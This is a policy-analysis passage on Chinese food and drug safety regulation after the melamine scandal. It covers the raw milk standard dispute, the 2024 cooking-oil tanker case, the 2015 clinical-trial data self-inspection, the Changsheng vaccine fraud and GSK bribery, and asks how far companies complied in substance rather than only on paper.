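Afterwards, the national association of dairy producers coordinated the scheme under which the 22 companies compensated the children's families. An association is well placed to do this because it can collect money from many companies at once and spare parents from proving whose powder harmed their child. But it also represents the companies that pay, so it has a reason to keep the awards low. And industry-wide compensation arranged after a disaster does little to make any one company report a problem early.

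The association's public statements didn't restore trust either. At a food safety forum in 2012, its chairman, Song Kungang, told the press that his grandson drank Chinese milk. A commentator in China Trade News (2012) accepted that the industry had made progress, but pointed out that the grandson's diet proved nothing about safety and that consumers wanted test results. The commentator also complained that the association was the first to speak up after every scandal and always defended the companies.

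A year later, Wei Ronglu, an official of a regional dairy association, estimated that more than 60 percent of the liquid milk on sale in China was milk powder mixed with water. The figure was a guess, though he called it conservative. The national association replied that the rules forbade this for fresh and pure milk, and that the authorities had effectively dealt with unlabelled reconstituted milk, according to Zhengzhou Evening News' *国内液态奶60%以上由奶粉冲兑* (2013). Consumers had to decide which industry source to believe.

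### The fight over the 2010 raw milk standard

After the scandal, the Ministry of Health and ten other ministries began rewriting China's dairy standards, and in 2010 the health ministry issued 66 of them. Dialogue Earth describes this as part of a badly needed clean-up, since a quarter of food standards had been in force for a decade or more, though officials should have reviewed them every five years. But one of the new standards caused a public row that nearly overshadowed the rest of the work.

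The Ministry of Health's *National food safety standard Raw Milk* (2010) requires at least 2.8 grams of protein per 100 grams of milk and allows up to 2 million bacteria per millilitre. Critics compared these limits with stricter earlier ones of 2.95 grams and 500,000 bacteria. The European and American limit for bacteria was 100,000.

#### The charge of capture

Wei Ronglu, who helped draft the dairy standards, told the People's Daily that the experts had agreed on 500,000 bacteria and 2.95 grams of protein, but that someone had changed both numbers at the last minute. When he asked why, he was told the changes were "the result of coordination among various parts", according to Shine's *Dairy firms accused of setting low standards*. Zeng Shouying, who had worked on dairy standards since 1962, cited an internal file that named Yili as the drafter of the standard for raw milk, Mengniu for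 pasteurised milk and Bright Dairy for yogurt.

Wang Dingmian, who headed a dairy association in southern China, called the new limits a disgrace and blamed pressure from producers who wanted to cut costs. Not all large companies defended the limits in public. Guo Benheng, the president of Bright Dairy, said the raw milk standards were nearly the lowest in the world, according to Shine's *Experts say milk standards too low*.

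#### The defence

Nadamude, the secretary general of Inner Mongolia's dairy association, gave the fullest defence in Beijing Review (2011). He admitted that the standard had dropped significantly but said the new limits did not endanger health. About 70 percent of dairy farms had fewer than 100 cows and couldn't guarantee clean milk of steady quality. Demand from dairies also exceeded supply by 40 to 50 percent. He argued that stricter limits would force most small farmers to pour away their milk or kill their cows. Government authorities also said they had chosen a loose standard to avoid driving small and medium-sized dairies out of business.

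Wu Jiang, another contributor to the debate, argued that a stricter standard might lead producers to cheat again, since some had used melamine to reach a standard their milk could not meet. This is a reasonable point about the protein minimum, because a farmer whose cows give milk with 2.85 percent protein has less reason to adulterate it if the law accepts 2.8 percent. But the argument supports better testing at least as strongly as it supports a lower minimum, and it doesn't apply to limits on bacteria, which melamine can't hide.

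The health ministry also disputed the critics' comparison. According to FoodNavigator's *Chinese dairy standards under fire* (2011), the ministry said in a notice that the original standard had four grades, with limits from 500,000 to 4 million bacteria per millilitre. By that account, the critics had compared the new limit with the one for the old top grade, and the maximum bacteria count allowed in the milk dairies bought had actually fallen. Nobody denied that the protein minimum had also fallen.

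Lu Jiaping, a food scientist at the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, believed small farms could improve. In its second article on the dispute, published in December, Beijing Review (2011) quoted Lu's view that most farmers could meet a strict bacterial limit and that the government should encourage them with higher milk prices. Consumers would probably have paid part of the cost, because producers pass the cost of stricter rules on through retail prices, as Li and Cui (2015) observe in their study of the new standards' costs and benefits.

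#### A consumer asks for the minutes

The ministry denied giving in to industry pressure (eFeedLink, 2011). To check this, Zhao Zhengjun, a consumer from Henan province, asked the ministry in January 2012 for the minutes of the committee that had reviewed the standard. He had noticed that the new standard, unlike the 1986 standard for buying fresh milk, did not name its drafters.

The ministry refused, at first saying that the committee was a "technical body" whose minutes fell outside the disclosure rules. After Zhao sued, the ministry argued in court that the minutes were part of an internal process and that releasing them might affect social stability. In October 2012 a Beijing court told the ministry to reconsider and give Zhao a new answer, but didn't order it to release the minutes (China Youth Daily, 2012). Cheng Jie, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told the newspaper that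 it was quite normal for dairy companies, farmers and consumers to argue for their own interests before a decision, and there was no need to conceal it.

The evidence for capture is substantial but incomplete. Two insiders described drafting by companies and a late change, but neither could say who ordered the change. The concern for small farms may also have been sincere, because a low limit helped both the farmers who sold the milk and the large dairies that wanted plenty of it at a low price. The ministry's denial is hard to believe because it withheld the minutes, which might have shown whose argument won.

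Nadamude had defended the two disputed limits as suited to an industry at an early stage of development. Fifteen years later, they are still in force. China amended the standard twice in 2025 without tightening either limit. USDA's *Amendment Sheet for National Food Safety Standard Raw Milk Released* (2025) shows that the March amendment changed only the acidity range for cow's milk. The later amendment concerned the acidity of goat's milk, according to ChemLinked's *China Consults on 28 National Food Safety Standards and Amendment Sheets* (2025).

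### What changed for infant formula

The government imposed much stricter rules on formula than on raw milk. It started by reducing the number of producers, requiring every dairy to apply for a new licence. Nearly half of the country's 1,176 dairies failed to get one, and the quality inspectorate ordered them to stop production. The licensing rules required inspectors to check whether a dairy had a system for testing each batch of incoming raw milk and recording the result, and how it handled rejected batches. A plant that only packed other companies' products could not get a licence.

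The Food Safety Law of 2009 banned inspection exemptions for food. It also replaced overlapping and sometimes contradictory food safety standards with a single national set. In 2013 regulators tightened the licensing conditions for formula makers again, and the press expected the review to force mergers.

The 2015 revision of the law went further. Under Article 81, a formula maker must control quality from incoming ingredients to finished product and test every batch before it leaves the factory. It must also register each powdered formula recipe with the national regulator and submit research showing that it is safe and scientifically sound. A company may not sell the same recipe under different brand names.

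Before recipe registration, a company could sell the same powder under many brands, and if one brand got a bad name, parents might switch to another without knowing it was the same product. Registration reduced the number of brands and recipes, so inspectors have less to keep track of and a producer has more to lose from a single scandal. The regulator can also refuse a recipe, so a company needs outside approval before it sells anything.

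Batch testing is less independent, because the company tests its own products. It is still better than the 2008 system, because the law requires the test, national standards specify what the laboratory must look for, and state inspectors can check the company's results against their own samples of the same product from shops. But testing every batch helps only if the test can detect the problem. In 2008, a dairy could have measured the nitrogen in every batch it bought and still accepted all the contaminated ones.

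In 2025 lawmakers extended the registration system to liquid infant formula, which it had not covered. In January 2026 the market regulator issued rules for licensing liquid formula makers.

Consolidation probably helped, but size doesn't guarantee safety. Sanlu's large size had helped it win an exemption. Fewer, larger companies are easier to inspect, but they also have more influence when a ministry drafts its standards, as the dispute over raw milk suggests.

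### How much safer is the milk?

Test results from 2008 are fairly detailed. The state inspectorate published its findings, researchers tested powders from affected families' homes, and foreign governments tested Chinese exports. By the end of January 2009, the World Health Organization had gathered more than 400 positive results for melamine in foods ranging from infant formula to biscuits and eggs.

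The clean-up was incomplete at first. Powder containing melamine reappeared on the Chinese market in 2010, according to *The Clinical Profile and Prognosis of Chinese Children with Melamine-Induced Kidney Disease*, a review of medical studies. Evidently the recall had missed some of the powder, or someone had kept it to sell later.

More recent assessments are favourable, though they depend heavily on Chinese official and industry data. Alatansha and colleagues (2026), in an overview of the industry for a Japanese livestock bulletin, write that Chinese dairy quality now rivals that of developed countries. Regulators also pass nearly all the formula they sample. That is encouraging, but the regulator that runs the sampling is also responsible for the product's safety, so a high pass rate reflects well on the regulator too.

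Better evidence is that no outbreak of kidney stones in babies on the scale of 2008 has followed. Such an outbreak would be hard to hide for long, because kidney stones are normally rare in babies and doctors would notice them. A few sick infants in Gansu were enough to expose the 2008 outbreak. Formula makers therefore probably changed the contents of their products, not only their paperwork.

It is much harder to say which reform helped most. Within a few years, the government closed factories, changed the tests, abolished exemptions and punished offenders, while parents bought more foreign brands. Any of these changes could have improved the milk without the others.

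The number of reported scandals is a poor guide to overall food safety. The press has reported far fewer in recent years, but ChinaFile cites censorship as one reason. Some risks also cause harm slowly. In 2013, inspectors in Guangzhou found unsafe levels of cadmium, a toxic metal, in nearly half the rice they tested, much of which came from polluted soil in Hunan province. Eating such rice doesn't cause sudden illness, so without published tests the public would have no reason to suspect it.

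### What certificates and audits can reach

Food companies often rely on certificates to judge suppliers they can't watch. An auditor visits a farm or factory, inspects the premises and records, and confirms that the supplier follows a standard. This verification covers only the site on the day of the visit, plus whatever the supplier recorded on other days.

Even auditing suppliers is difficult when the farms are small. A dairy that processes 500 tonnes of milk a day would need 500 farms if they had 50 cows apiece and each cow gave 20 kilograms a day. An auditor who visited one farm each working day would take about two years to see them all. The dairy could audit the collecting stations instead, but the adulteration in 2008 took place there, and a station manager can hide the melamine on the day of an audit.

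In *On Feeding the Masses* (2018), for which he interviewed more than 200 food safety regulators and producers, the political scientist John Yasuda argues that China's failures come largely from the difficulty of governing such a large and varied food system. What works at one level of government or in one place can cause problems in another, an effect he calls "scale externalities". He told Levitt, in *China's top-down food safety system is failing*, that blaming corrupt officials for everything was an oversimplification. Many officials and producers wanted safer food, but they struggled to build an integrated solution within a system that was both centrally driven and fragmented.

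Yasuda's account helps explain why food can remain unsafe despite more rules and certificates. A ministry can write one national standard, but those who must apply it range from exporters with their own laboratories to families with a few cows. In a policy memorandum for MacroPolo, he identified weak supply-chain management, unchecked microbiological hazards and poor coordination between levels of government as continuing problems despite years of state effort.

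In the melamine case, size helps explain how adulterated milk got into Sanlu's factories unnoticed, but not why Sanlu kept quiet after its own tests found melamine in June, or why city officials withheld the news for another month. Those decisions involved a small number of people in one city, each of whom could have reported the contamination.

The exemption system also shows how a certificate can make things worse. Companies earned exemptions through past performance, then skipped the inspections that would have revealed whether that performance had lasted. If a certificate leads to fewer checks, there needs to be another way to detect a decline.

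### Cooking oil in fuel tankers

The 2024 tanker scandal involved large, established companies, and it happened after lawmakers had strengthened the food safety law several times. On 2 July the Beijing News published an investigation by Han Futao, who had followed tanker trucks for weeks (partly translated in China Media Project, 2024). One truck left a coal-processing complex in Ningxia, in north-western China, on 16 May with a liquid made from coal and unloaded it on the coast two days later. On 21 May, without being cleaned, it took on 31.86 tonnes of soybean oil at a plant of the private company Hopefull.

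Drivers told the newspaper that this was an open secret in the trade. Carriers wanted to avoid the cost of cleaning and the long journey home with an empty tank. Some oil producers were supposed to check the tanks but did not do so strictly.

An official investigation confirmed the main facts in August. A second truck had carried 35.91 tonnes of oil from a subsidiary of Sinograin, the state grain company, after delivering a coal-based product. Of the oil in the two trucks, 21.6 tonnes went to consumers in Inner Mongolia and 11 tonnes to animal feed, and officials seized the rest, according to Shine's *China slaps heavy fines, charges in edible oil transport scandal*. Authorities fined seven companies about 11 million yuan in total, and police arrested both drivers.

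#### A receipt made after the event

The owner of the Sinograin truck produced a cleaning receipt dated 23 May for about 500 yuan, but he had obtained it on 3 July, the day after the story came out, according to Caixin's *State Council's Food Safety Office Reports on Investigation and Handling of Tanker* (2024). The forged receipt was meant to satisfy investigators and can't have deceived the plant, which loaded the truck in May. The other driver said he had cleaned his tank on 20 May, but police found no registered cleaning business along his route, according to Sixth Tone's *Cooking Oil Scandal* (2024).

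The regulator fined one of the transport companies 1.51 million yuan. If cleaning normally cost 500 yuan, skipping it would save money on average only if the chance of discovery was below about 1 in 3,000 per trip, ignoring the time saved. Carriers apparently thought the chance was that low, or left the decision to drivers who would never have to pay such a fine. They had some reason to think they wouldn't be caught, because a local news report had described the same mixing of cargoes in 2005, according to Probe International's *Panic over report on use of fuel tankers to transport cooking oil* (2024), and the practice continued for another nineteen years.

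#### Who was responsible for the truck?

An audit of Hopefull's plant could have found clean machinery and excellent soybean oil, because the contamination happened later, in the tanker truck. Until the scandal, each company could treat the cleanliness of the tank as another company's responsibility. Hopefull said that the truck was not its own and that customers collected bulk oil themselves, according to *China Media Revealed Contamination of Edible Oils with Residual Chemical Oils* (Bao, 2024). The investigators rejected this kind of defence, held the producers liable too, and objected to a sales contract that made the buyer responsible for transport.

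The rules were also partly voluntary. The Food Safety Law already prohibited transporting food together with toxic substances and required clean containers, but the detailed standard that called for dedicated tankers was only a recommendation. Many companies ignored it, although Wang Xingguo, a food scientist, told the Beijing News that they were still supposed to treat it as a minimum for their own standards.

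China had applied a firmer rule to imported oil for more than a decade. Under a 2012 notice from the national quarantine agency, importers had to declare the last three cargoes held in the container that carried their oil. The most recent had to be food or a substance on an approved list. So regulators knew about the danger and had a workable way to control it, but hadn't extended the rule to domestic trucks.

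#### Was it only two trucks?

The government also searched the cooking oil supply chain nationwide and reported no similar cases. This is only weak evidence that the problem was rare. Inspections began after the story had made national headlines, so carriers had time and reason to start washing their tanks. Earlier dirty loads would also have been hard to detect once the oil was gone. Reporters who followed trucks before carriers were on guard found two dirty loads within days of each other, and drivers described the practice as common. But the drivers may have exaggerated, and two trucks are too few to estimate a national rate.

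In both the melamine and tanker cases, newspapers exposed what private checks and state inspectors had missed or kept quiet. The China Media Project points out that such investigations were common until about 2008 and have since become rare. Companies that cut corners now have less to fear from reporters, so food safety depends more on official inspections.

### The transport rules since 2024

The government replaced the recommendation with a mandatory hygiene standard for bulk transport of edible vegetable oil, which took effect in February 2025. In September 2025 lawmakers amended the Food Safety Law itself. Under the amendment, a carrier needs a permit to move certain liquid foods in bulk by road, and its tanks may carry nothing but food. The duties now cover the whole journey:

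1. The sender checks the carrier's permit and makes sure that the tank is fit for food.
2. The carrier marks the tank as food-only, cleans it as the rules require and keeps transport records.
3. The receiver checks the permit, the records and the seal on the tank.

Permits became compulsory on 1 July 2026 and cover fourteen kinds of liquid food, including vegetable oil, vinegar, wine and syrups, according to Huanqiu's *植物油、酒类等纳入运输许可管理 7月起须持证上路* (2026). The regulator says the list includes most of the food now carried in tankers.

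Requiring labelled tanks that carry only food is a better design than requiring a cleaning receipt. A food-only tank doesn't need a receipt to prove that someone washed out a chemical, and a passer-by can see if a truck with a food label is parked at a chemical plant. The sender and receiver also each have a legal duty to check, so neither can shift all the responsibility to the other by contract.

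The penalties for false paperwork are mild, though Xinhua's *China adopts amendment to food safety law* (2025) calls them severe. A company that forges a cleaning certificate, or fails to make the required checks, first gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. It is fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses to do so. The fine for carrying these foods without a permit is higher, at 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. Contaminated food can bring far larger penalties under other parts of the law, as the fines of 2024 showed, but only if someone discovers the contamination. Until then, a sender that signs the checklist without looking inside the tank risks little more than a warning.

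## When did Chinese drug makers really comply, and when only on paper?

In July 2015 China's drug regulator told companies to check the clinical trial data behind their pending applications. It offered to let them withdraw applications without punishment and threatened to inspect the rest. Within a year companies had withdrawn 83 percent of the applications that depended on trials. Most withdrew only after the regulator had begun refusing applications, so the inspections probably mattered more than the pledges of honesty companies had signed. Factory certificates and a marketing code had much less effect, and one of China's largest vaccine makers falsified its production records throughout the reforms.

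### Certified factories, dangerous drugs

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules require a drug factory to train its staff, test its ingredients, follow the approved process and record how it made each batch. From July 2004, Chinese factories needed a GMP certificate to make finished medicines. In 2006, two companies with certificates sold injections that killed patients.

Qiqihar No. 2 Pharmaceutical had ordered propylene glycol, a fairly harmless solvent, but a trader sent it diethylene glycol, which is cheaper and poisonous. The two liquids look alike, but diethylene glycol is about 8 percent denser. The factory's laboratory measured a density that was wrong for propylene glycol, but the head of the laboratory had the figure changed to a normal one and approved the solvent for use. At the other company, Anhui Huayuan, workers overloaded the steriliser and sterilised an antibiotic drip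 at a lower temperature and for less time than the approved process required.

Both factories had the equipment and written procedures they needed to prevent the deaths. An inspector certifying them could check those things, but not what the staff would do on an ordinary day with an order to fill.

Testing the finished product can miss bad manufacturing. Suppose poor sterilisation leaves one bottle in a thousand contaminated. A batch of 50,000 bottles will contain about 50 that could kill someone, but a laboratory that tests twenty bottles from the batch will find nothing 98 percent of the time. *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions* points out that medicines that meet the test specifications but come from a bad process are hard to detect except by visiting the factory. National inspectors made 234 such visits in 2018, when China had about 7,000 registered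 drug manufacturers. That rate works out to about one visit per factory every thirty years, although provincial inspectors also make visits.

*Identifying market risk for substandard and falsified medicines*, a study of China, Indonesia, Turkey and Romania, gives two more reasons why GMP certificates are unreliable. Regulators are short of resources, and politicians who want to protect local industry sometimes obstruct inspections.

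Zheng Xiaoyu, who ran China's drug regulator until 2005, took bribes worth about 6.5 million yuan from drug companies, and the state executed him in July 2007. According to *A price and use comparison of generic versus originator cardiovascular medicines*, the agency had approved 177,000 drug applications before 2007, and it even gave "new drug" licences to products that differed from existing ones only in dose or packaging. The agency tightened its registration rules in October 2007.

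Certificates continued for another twelve years. In 2017 inspectors revisited 428 manufacturers, many of them chosen because they looked risky. The inspectors failed 37 and sent warning letters to about 108 others, according to the CFDA's *2017 Drug Inspection Report* (2018). Some of the failed factories had reset the clocks on their laboratory computers before running tests, or had no original records to support their results. In December 2019 a revised drug law abolished the separate GMP certificate. Factories must still follow the GMP rules, but they can no longer use a five-year certificate as proof that they do.

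### The self-inspection order of 2015

A company must test a new medicine on people and send the results to the regulator before it can sell the medicine. For a generic, which is a copy of an existing medicine, the main test is usually a bioequivalence trial. This trial compares how much of the drug reaches volunteers' blood from the copy and from the original.

By 2015 the system for reviewing these results was overwhelmed. The regulator, then called the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), had a backlog of 18,597 applications at the end of 2014 and only about 70 reviewers (Jia, Ma and colleagues, *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, 2023). Companies also had little reason to run trials carefully. Researchers quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology said that permission to start a trial was hard to get but generics that got it were often approved, so companies stopped taking the trial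 itself seriously.

The CFDA's order of 22 July 2015 covered 1,622 pending applications. Companies had to compare their databases with the original records, check that the trial participants had really taken part, and account for the drugs and blood samples used. By 25 August they had to submit a report on each application, with a pledge of truthfulness signed by the company's legal representative. A company that found false or incomplete data could withdraw its application until then.

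Under the order, companies that didn't withdraw their applications could face unannounced inspections. If inspectors found false data, the CFDA would accept no applications from the company for three years, publish the names of those responsible and blacklist them. A hospital that had faked data would lose the right to run trials. Companies couldn't avoid the choice by staying silent, because the CFDA would refuse any application without a report.

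#### Who withdrew, and when

By the first deadline, companies had withdrawn only 317 applications, a fifth of the total, according to the *Inspection Report for Drug Clinical Trial Data* (2016) by CFDI, the CFDA's inspection centre. They submitted reports for another 1,094 and asked for exemption from trials for 193. Withdrawals accelerated after the CFDA announced its first refusals on 11 November.

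| Date of announcement | What the CFDA announced | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2015 | Withdrawals by the first deadline | 317 |
| 11 November 2015 | First refusals | 11 |
| 26 November to 31 December 2015 | Withdrawals | 606 |
| 7 December 2015 | Second refusals | 13 |
| 20 January to 27 May 2016 | Withdrawals | 242 |
| 28 April 2016 | Third refusals | 6 |

By the end of June 2016, companies had withdrawn 1,193 applications. That is 83 percent of the 1,429 applications left after excluding the 193 exempt cases, as The Pharma Letter's *China FDA official views new drug clinical trial data verification* (2016) explains.

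About 880 of those withdrawals came after the August deadline. Almost all must have been applications for which a company had already filed a report and a signed pledge, so companies eventually withdrew about four-fifths of the applications they had vouched for. A signed pledge was therefore very weak evidence that the data were sound.

Fear of inspectors is the obvious explanation for the change of mind, but the CFDA had also published its detailed inspection criteria on 10 November, the day before the first refusals. Until then, companies had no detailed standard to check themselves against (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2021). Some may honestly have thought in August that their data were good enough, then learned from the criteria that they weren't.

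The CFDA also let companies withdraw for longer than it had promised in the order. From March 2016, the inspection centre published the names of the drugs it was about to inspect and then waited ten working days. Companies could still withdraw during that time, but not once the centre had told them the inspection date. Companies withdrew 16 of the first 69 drugs listed. Under a 2017 CFDA notice, the regulator named companies that withdrew before an inspection but didn't pursue them further.

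#### What the inspectors found

Some of the falsification was crude. Several bioequivalence trials used the company's own product in place of the original, so they compared the copy with itself. One laboratory reported analysing its samples between April and July 2010 on a machine whose factory certificate was dated March 2011. At another site, an employee who joined the hospital in August 2008 had filled in the drug storeroom's temperature log from January of that year. In some larger trials, the researchers had written the diaries that patients were supposed to keep.

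Inspectors caught much of this by comparing records that different people or machines had made for different purposes. A company that invents a blood test result also has to make it consistent with the machine's delivery papers, the computer's log of when each file changed and the hospital's staff records. The logs were especially useful. In some trials they contained more test runs than the study had reported, which suggests that someone had repeated the test until it gave the result they wanted.

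By the end of September 2016, the CFDA had checked 117 applications and refused 30 because of doubts about authenticity. It was investigating 27 applications, along with 11 hospitals and research contractors, for suspected fraud. In its first two years, the programme grew to 2,033 applications, and companies withdrew 1,316 of them. Inspectors visited the sites behind 313 applications and suspected fabrication in 38 of them, according to official figures that the law firm Han Kun (2022) cites.

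#### Why a withdrawal need not mean fraud

News reports claimed, based on the withdrawals, that 80 percent of China's clinical trial data were fraudulent. The CFDA rejected this in October 2016. In a note on the agency's website, which BioWorld quotes, an official said that some companies had withdrawn because their trials broke the rules of good clinical practice, and some because they had lost records or couldn't trace a result to its source. Others had untruthful data, and the official didn't rule out that some of it was deliberate.

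The official had an interest in playing down the fraud, since the CFDA had supervised these trials, but the incentives support the argument. Suppose an approval is worth 10 million yuan to a company, and a failed inspection would cost it 40 million in bans and lost business. If withdrawing costs nothing, the company should keep its application in only when it is at least 80 percent sure of passing. An honest company might well be less sure than that if a hospital had been careless and records were missing. A company that withdrew could also repeat or complete the trial and apply again.

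The published figures show only that the true rate of fraud was between 2 and 86 percent. The minimum, which the CFDA itself mentioned, counts just the 30 refusals among 1,429 applications, and inspectors never saw most of the trials. The maximum adds every withdrawal. The applications that inspectors did check aren't a fair sample, since the companies with the worst data had the strongest reason to withdraw before an inspection.

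Fraud was probably less common in trials for foreign markets. The European Medicines Agency said it had coordinated twelve inspections of Chinese trials since 2000 and had critical findings in only one (Fassbender, 2016, *CFDA: reports of clinical trial data fraud 'not fact based'*). Twelve is a small number, but companies running those trials knew that a European inspector might come. Of the CFDA's 30 refusals, 26 concerned bioequivalence trials, which mostly test cheap generics for the Chinese market.

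Even by the regulator's account, the order, unlike earlier rules, kept hundreds of medicines with unreliable evidence off the market, at least until someone repeated the studies. The CFDA did this with about 170 inspectors because the companies themselves did most of the work of separating reliable evidence from unreliable. By the end of June 2016, the inspectors had visited the sites for only 68 drugs. A similar order for AI developers would need the same credible threat of inspection.

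### Harsher penalties, and better trials?

In May 2017 the CFDA set out new penalties for false trial data. Sidley's *CFDA Announces Penalties for Clinical Trial Data Integrity Violations* (2017) summarises how responsibility was divided between the company, the researchers and their contractors. The Chinese text of the notice defines fabrication to include swapping the test drug for another, dropping results without a reasonable explanation and hiding serious side effects. A company that fabricated data could not apply again for the same drug for three years, or for any drug for one year. That was milder than the three-year ban on all applications in the 2015 order. A hospital with three or more fabricated trials would lose its right to run clinical trials.

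The notice also gave hospitals and contractors a reason to report false data they found in a trial, since doing so could spare them punishment. The CFDA would then tell the company, which had fifteen days to withdraw. If the company refused and inspectors confirmed the report, it faced a heavier penalty than usual. So a company that wanted to hide bad data had to trust every hospital in the trial not to report it, even though a hospital could protect itself by reporting.

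Criminal liability came the same year. Under an interpretation from China's highest court and top prosecutors, research staff who deliberately supply false trial reports can go to prison for up to five years if the case is serious, as the lawyer Li Hongqi explained in a 2018 presentation. Serious cases include destroying original data and concealing serious adverse events. A 2021 amendment to the criminal law extended liability to people who use false data to register a drug.

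The revised drug law of 2019 also raised the administrative penalties. A company that obtains an approval with false data loses it, can't apply for another of the same kind for ten years and pays a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan. In serious cases, the managers responsible face fines, a ten-year ban from the industry and up to fifteen days in detention.

In June 2017 China joined the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards (*Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*). Membership commits the regulator to put the council's guidelines into effect. The regulator's current criteria for inspecting clinical trials, revised in 2026, refer to the council's latest guideline on good clinical practice and still require inspectors to compare the application with the original records on site. The drug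 review centre now chooses which trials to inspect by risk, so inspection is no longer automatic. It ordered 446 inspections in 2019, 439 in 2020 and 383 in 2021.

#### Did the trials get better?

No study has measured how honest Chinese trial data were before and after 2015, so the evidence is indirect. The inspectors' own reports are encouraging. In 2016, production sites passed 34 of 42 pre-approval inspections, and untraceable or untrue data were still a prominent problem, according to CFDI's *2016年度药品检查报告* (2017). In 2017, 42 of 45 passed, and the CFDA described such problems as "not prominent". Most of the drugs inspected that year had already had their trial data checked, which would explain the improvement. But chance could also explain a change from eight failures or withdrawals to three.

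Spending is better evidence of real compliance, because a company that wants only the paperwork has no reason to pay for more than the paperwork requires. Chen and her co-authors compared trial budgets at three Chinese hospitals for the three years before and after the order. For a domestic trial of a lung cancer drug, the payments they list rose from about 26,300 yuan to 48,900, apparently per patient. Most of the increase went to clinical research coordinators, who schedule visits, fill in forms and keep records in order. Hospitals had rarely charged for coordinators before 2015, but afterwards coordinators made up a third of the cost. Companies also began paying independent auditors 80,000 to 100,000 yuan for a two- or three-day check of a single site.

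Those companies were clearly buying something new, but part of what they bought may have been better-looking files. Chen and her co-authors believe that quality improved, but they didn't measure it. They also warn that some coordinators now assess patients' treatment, which is a doctor's job. *Quality problems of clinical trials in China*, a literature review, found 54 studies that described problems in how researchers carried out trials, including faults in consent, record-keeping and the handling of side effects.

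Chinese drug research has grown and become more original. By 2020, China had overtaken the United States in annual registered trials, according to *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026). Economists disagree about how much the regulator's reforms contributed. Jia and her co-authors found that applications to test new drugs rose most in the categories where waiting times fell most, and they credit the 2015 reform with 38 percent of the later increase in drugs aimed at new biological targets. Barwick and her co-authors attribute most of the growth they can explain to a 2016 change in health insurance that created a large market for innovative drugs. In their analysis of cancer trials, the 2015 application reform, international standards and industrial subsidies together explain less than 1 percent, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*.

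Neither study measures honesty, and a novel drug can be backed by made-up data. But Barwick and her co-authors also found that deals in which multinational companies license Chinese drugs had doubled since 2015. Foreign buyers risk their own money and usually examine the data first, so these deals suggest that the best Chinese trials now hold up when outsiders check them. The deals provide little evidence about the cheap generics that caused most of the trouble in 2015.

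### The Changsheng vaccine case

Changchun Changsheng was China's second-largest maker of human rabies vaccine, with revenue of 1.55 billion yuan in 2017. On 15 July 2018 the drug regulator announced that the company had falsified its production records, and it withdrew the company's GMP certificate.

From 2014, Changsheng mixed different batches of vaccine solution and made up batch numbers for the mixtures, according to *China's practical wisdom*, a study of the case. From 2016, it changed the batch numbers or production dates of 184 batches, giving them later expiry dates. In March and April 2018, it made nine batches from expired solution. It also concentrated weak solution a second time to bring it up to standard. Staff destroyed the original records and wrote new ones, and later replaced computer hard disks and surveillance camera memory cards to hide the fraud.

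Changsheng was cheating while the regulator was punishing false data in clinical trials. The 2015 order covered the evidence companies submitted to get a drug approved, but the cheating took place in the daily production of an already approved vaccine.

Production had its own controls, and Changsheng got past them. In 2017 inspectors visited 39 vaccine makers, every one in the country except a company that had stopped production to relocate, so they must have been to Changsheng during the fraud. The main problems they reported across the industry included poor process validation and the use of temporary staff for quality control, but not invented batch records.

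A state laboratory also has to release each batch of vaccine before the maker can sell it. It tests every batch for safety but only 5 to 10 percent for potency, and *Reforms in China's Vaccine Administration* reports that Changsheng's substandard batches in 2018 fell outside the sample. That is quite plausible for the nine batches made from expired solution, which had a 39 to 63 percent chance of all going untested for potency. But at those rates the laboratory would on average have tested 9 to 18 of the 184 batches with false numbers or dates, and the chance that it missed them all is below 1 in 10,000. More likely, it tested some and they passed, because a vaccine with a false date can still be potent enough on the day of the test and weaken before the expiry date on its label.

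The regulator discovered the fraud through an unannounced inspection, reportedly after a tip from an employee. Someone who worked there could know that the records were false without testing anything. The forgeries were complete and consistent enough that a routine inspection could miss them, but an inspector who had been warned could look for the missing originals.

In late 2017 the authorities had already found that about 250,000 doses of Changsheng's vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus were too weak. The penalty came only in July 2018 and was about 3.4 million yuan, or 0.2 percent of the company's annual revenue. In October 2018 the authorities punished the company far more harshly over its rabies vaccine, with fines and confiscations of 9.1 billion yuan, almost six years' revenue, and lifetime industry bans for the chairwoman, Gao Junfang, and other managers. The company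 went bankrupt the following year. A fine that large may frighten other companies, but Changsheng couldn't have paid it, so the bans and criminal charges against individuals probably deter managers more.

The Vaccine Administration Law took effect in December 2019. It was China's first comprehensive law on vaccines, according to *How to address vaccine hesitancy?*, and several of its provisions respond to the Changsheng case. Makers must record all production and testing data electronically. Provincial regulators station inspectors inside vaccine companies to observe production as well as review records. A company that fabricates production records or changes batch numbers faces a fine of 15 to 50 times the value of the vaccines, compared with three times in Changsheng's case. No vaccine fraud on the same scale has come to light since, but Changsheng's went undetected for four years.

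### Marketing codes and the GSK bribery case

Foreign drug companies in China have their own association, usually called RDPAC. It belongs to a larger federation of foreign-invested companies that the commerce ministry supervises, and its code of practice follows the international industry federation's code. Members may not give doctors cash or personal gifts to influence prescriptions. They may pay for a doctor's travel to a conference or for a lecture, as long as the event has a real scientific purpose and the hospitality is modest.

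The British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) was a member. In July 2013 Chinese police accused it of channelling up to 3 billion yuan through travel agencies and other firms, partly to bribe doctors, hospitals and officials. In September 2014, after a closed trial, a court in Changsha fined the company 3 billion yuan for bribery. The court also gave suspended prison sentences to Mark Reilly, the former head of GSK's Chinese business, and four other managers. GSK apologised and accepted the verdict.

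The bribes were disguised as spending that the code allowed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reached its own settlement with GSK in 2016, described payments that the company had recorded as conference costs, speakers' fees and marketing. Travel agencies issued inflated bills, or bills for events that never took place, which freed money for gifts and cash. A reviewer who checked the files against the code would have found an invitation, a scientific programme and an invoice, and would have had to call the hotel to discover that the meeting hadn't happened.

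GSK's internal controls failed as well. In early 2013 an anonymous informant sent the company detailed allegations about its Chinese sales staff. GSK investigated for four months and announced that it had found no evidence of bribery. Weeks later, the police made their case public. The police had a great advantage over a company's compliance department because they could question the travel agents and look through their accounts, but GSK also had an obvious interest in finding nothing.

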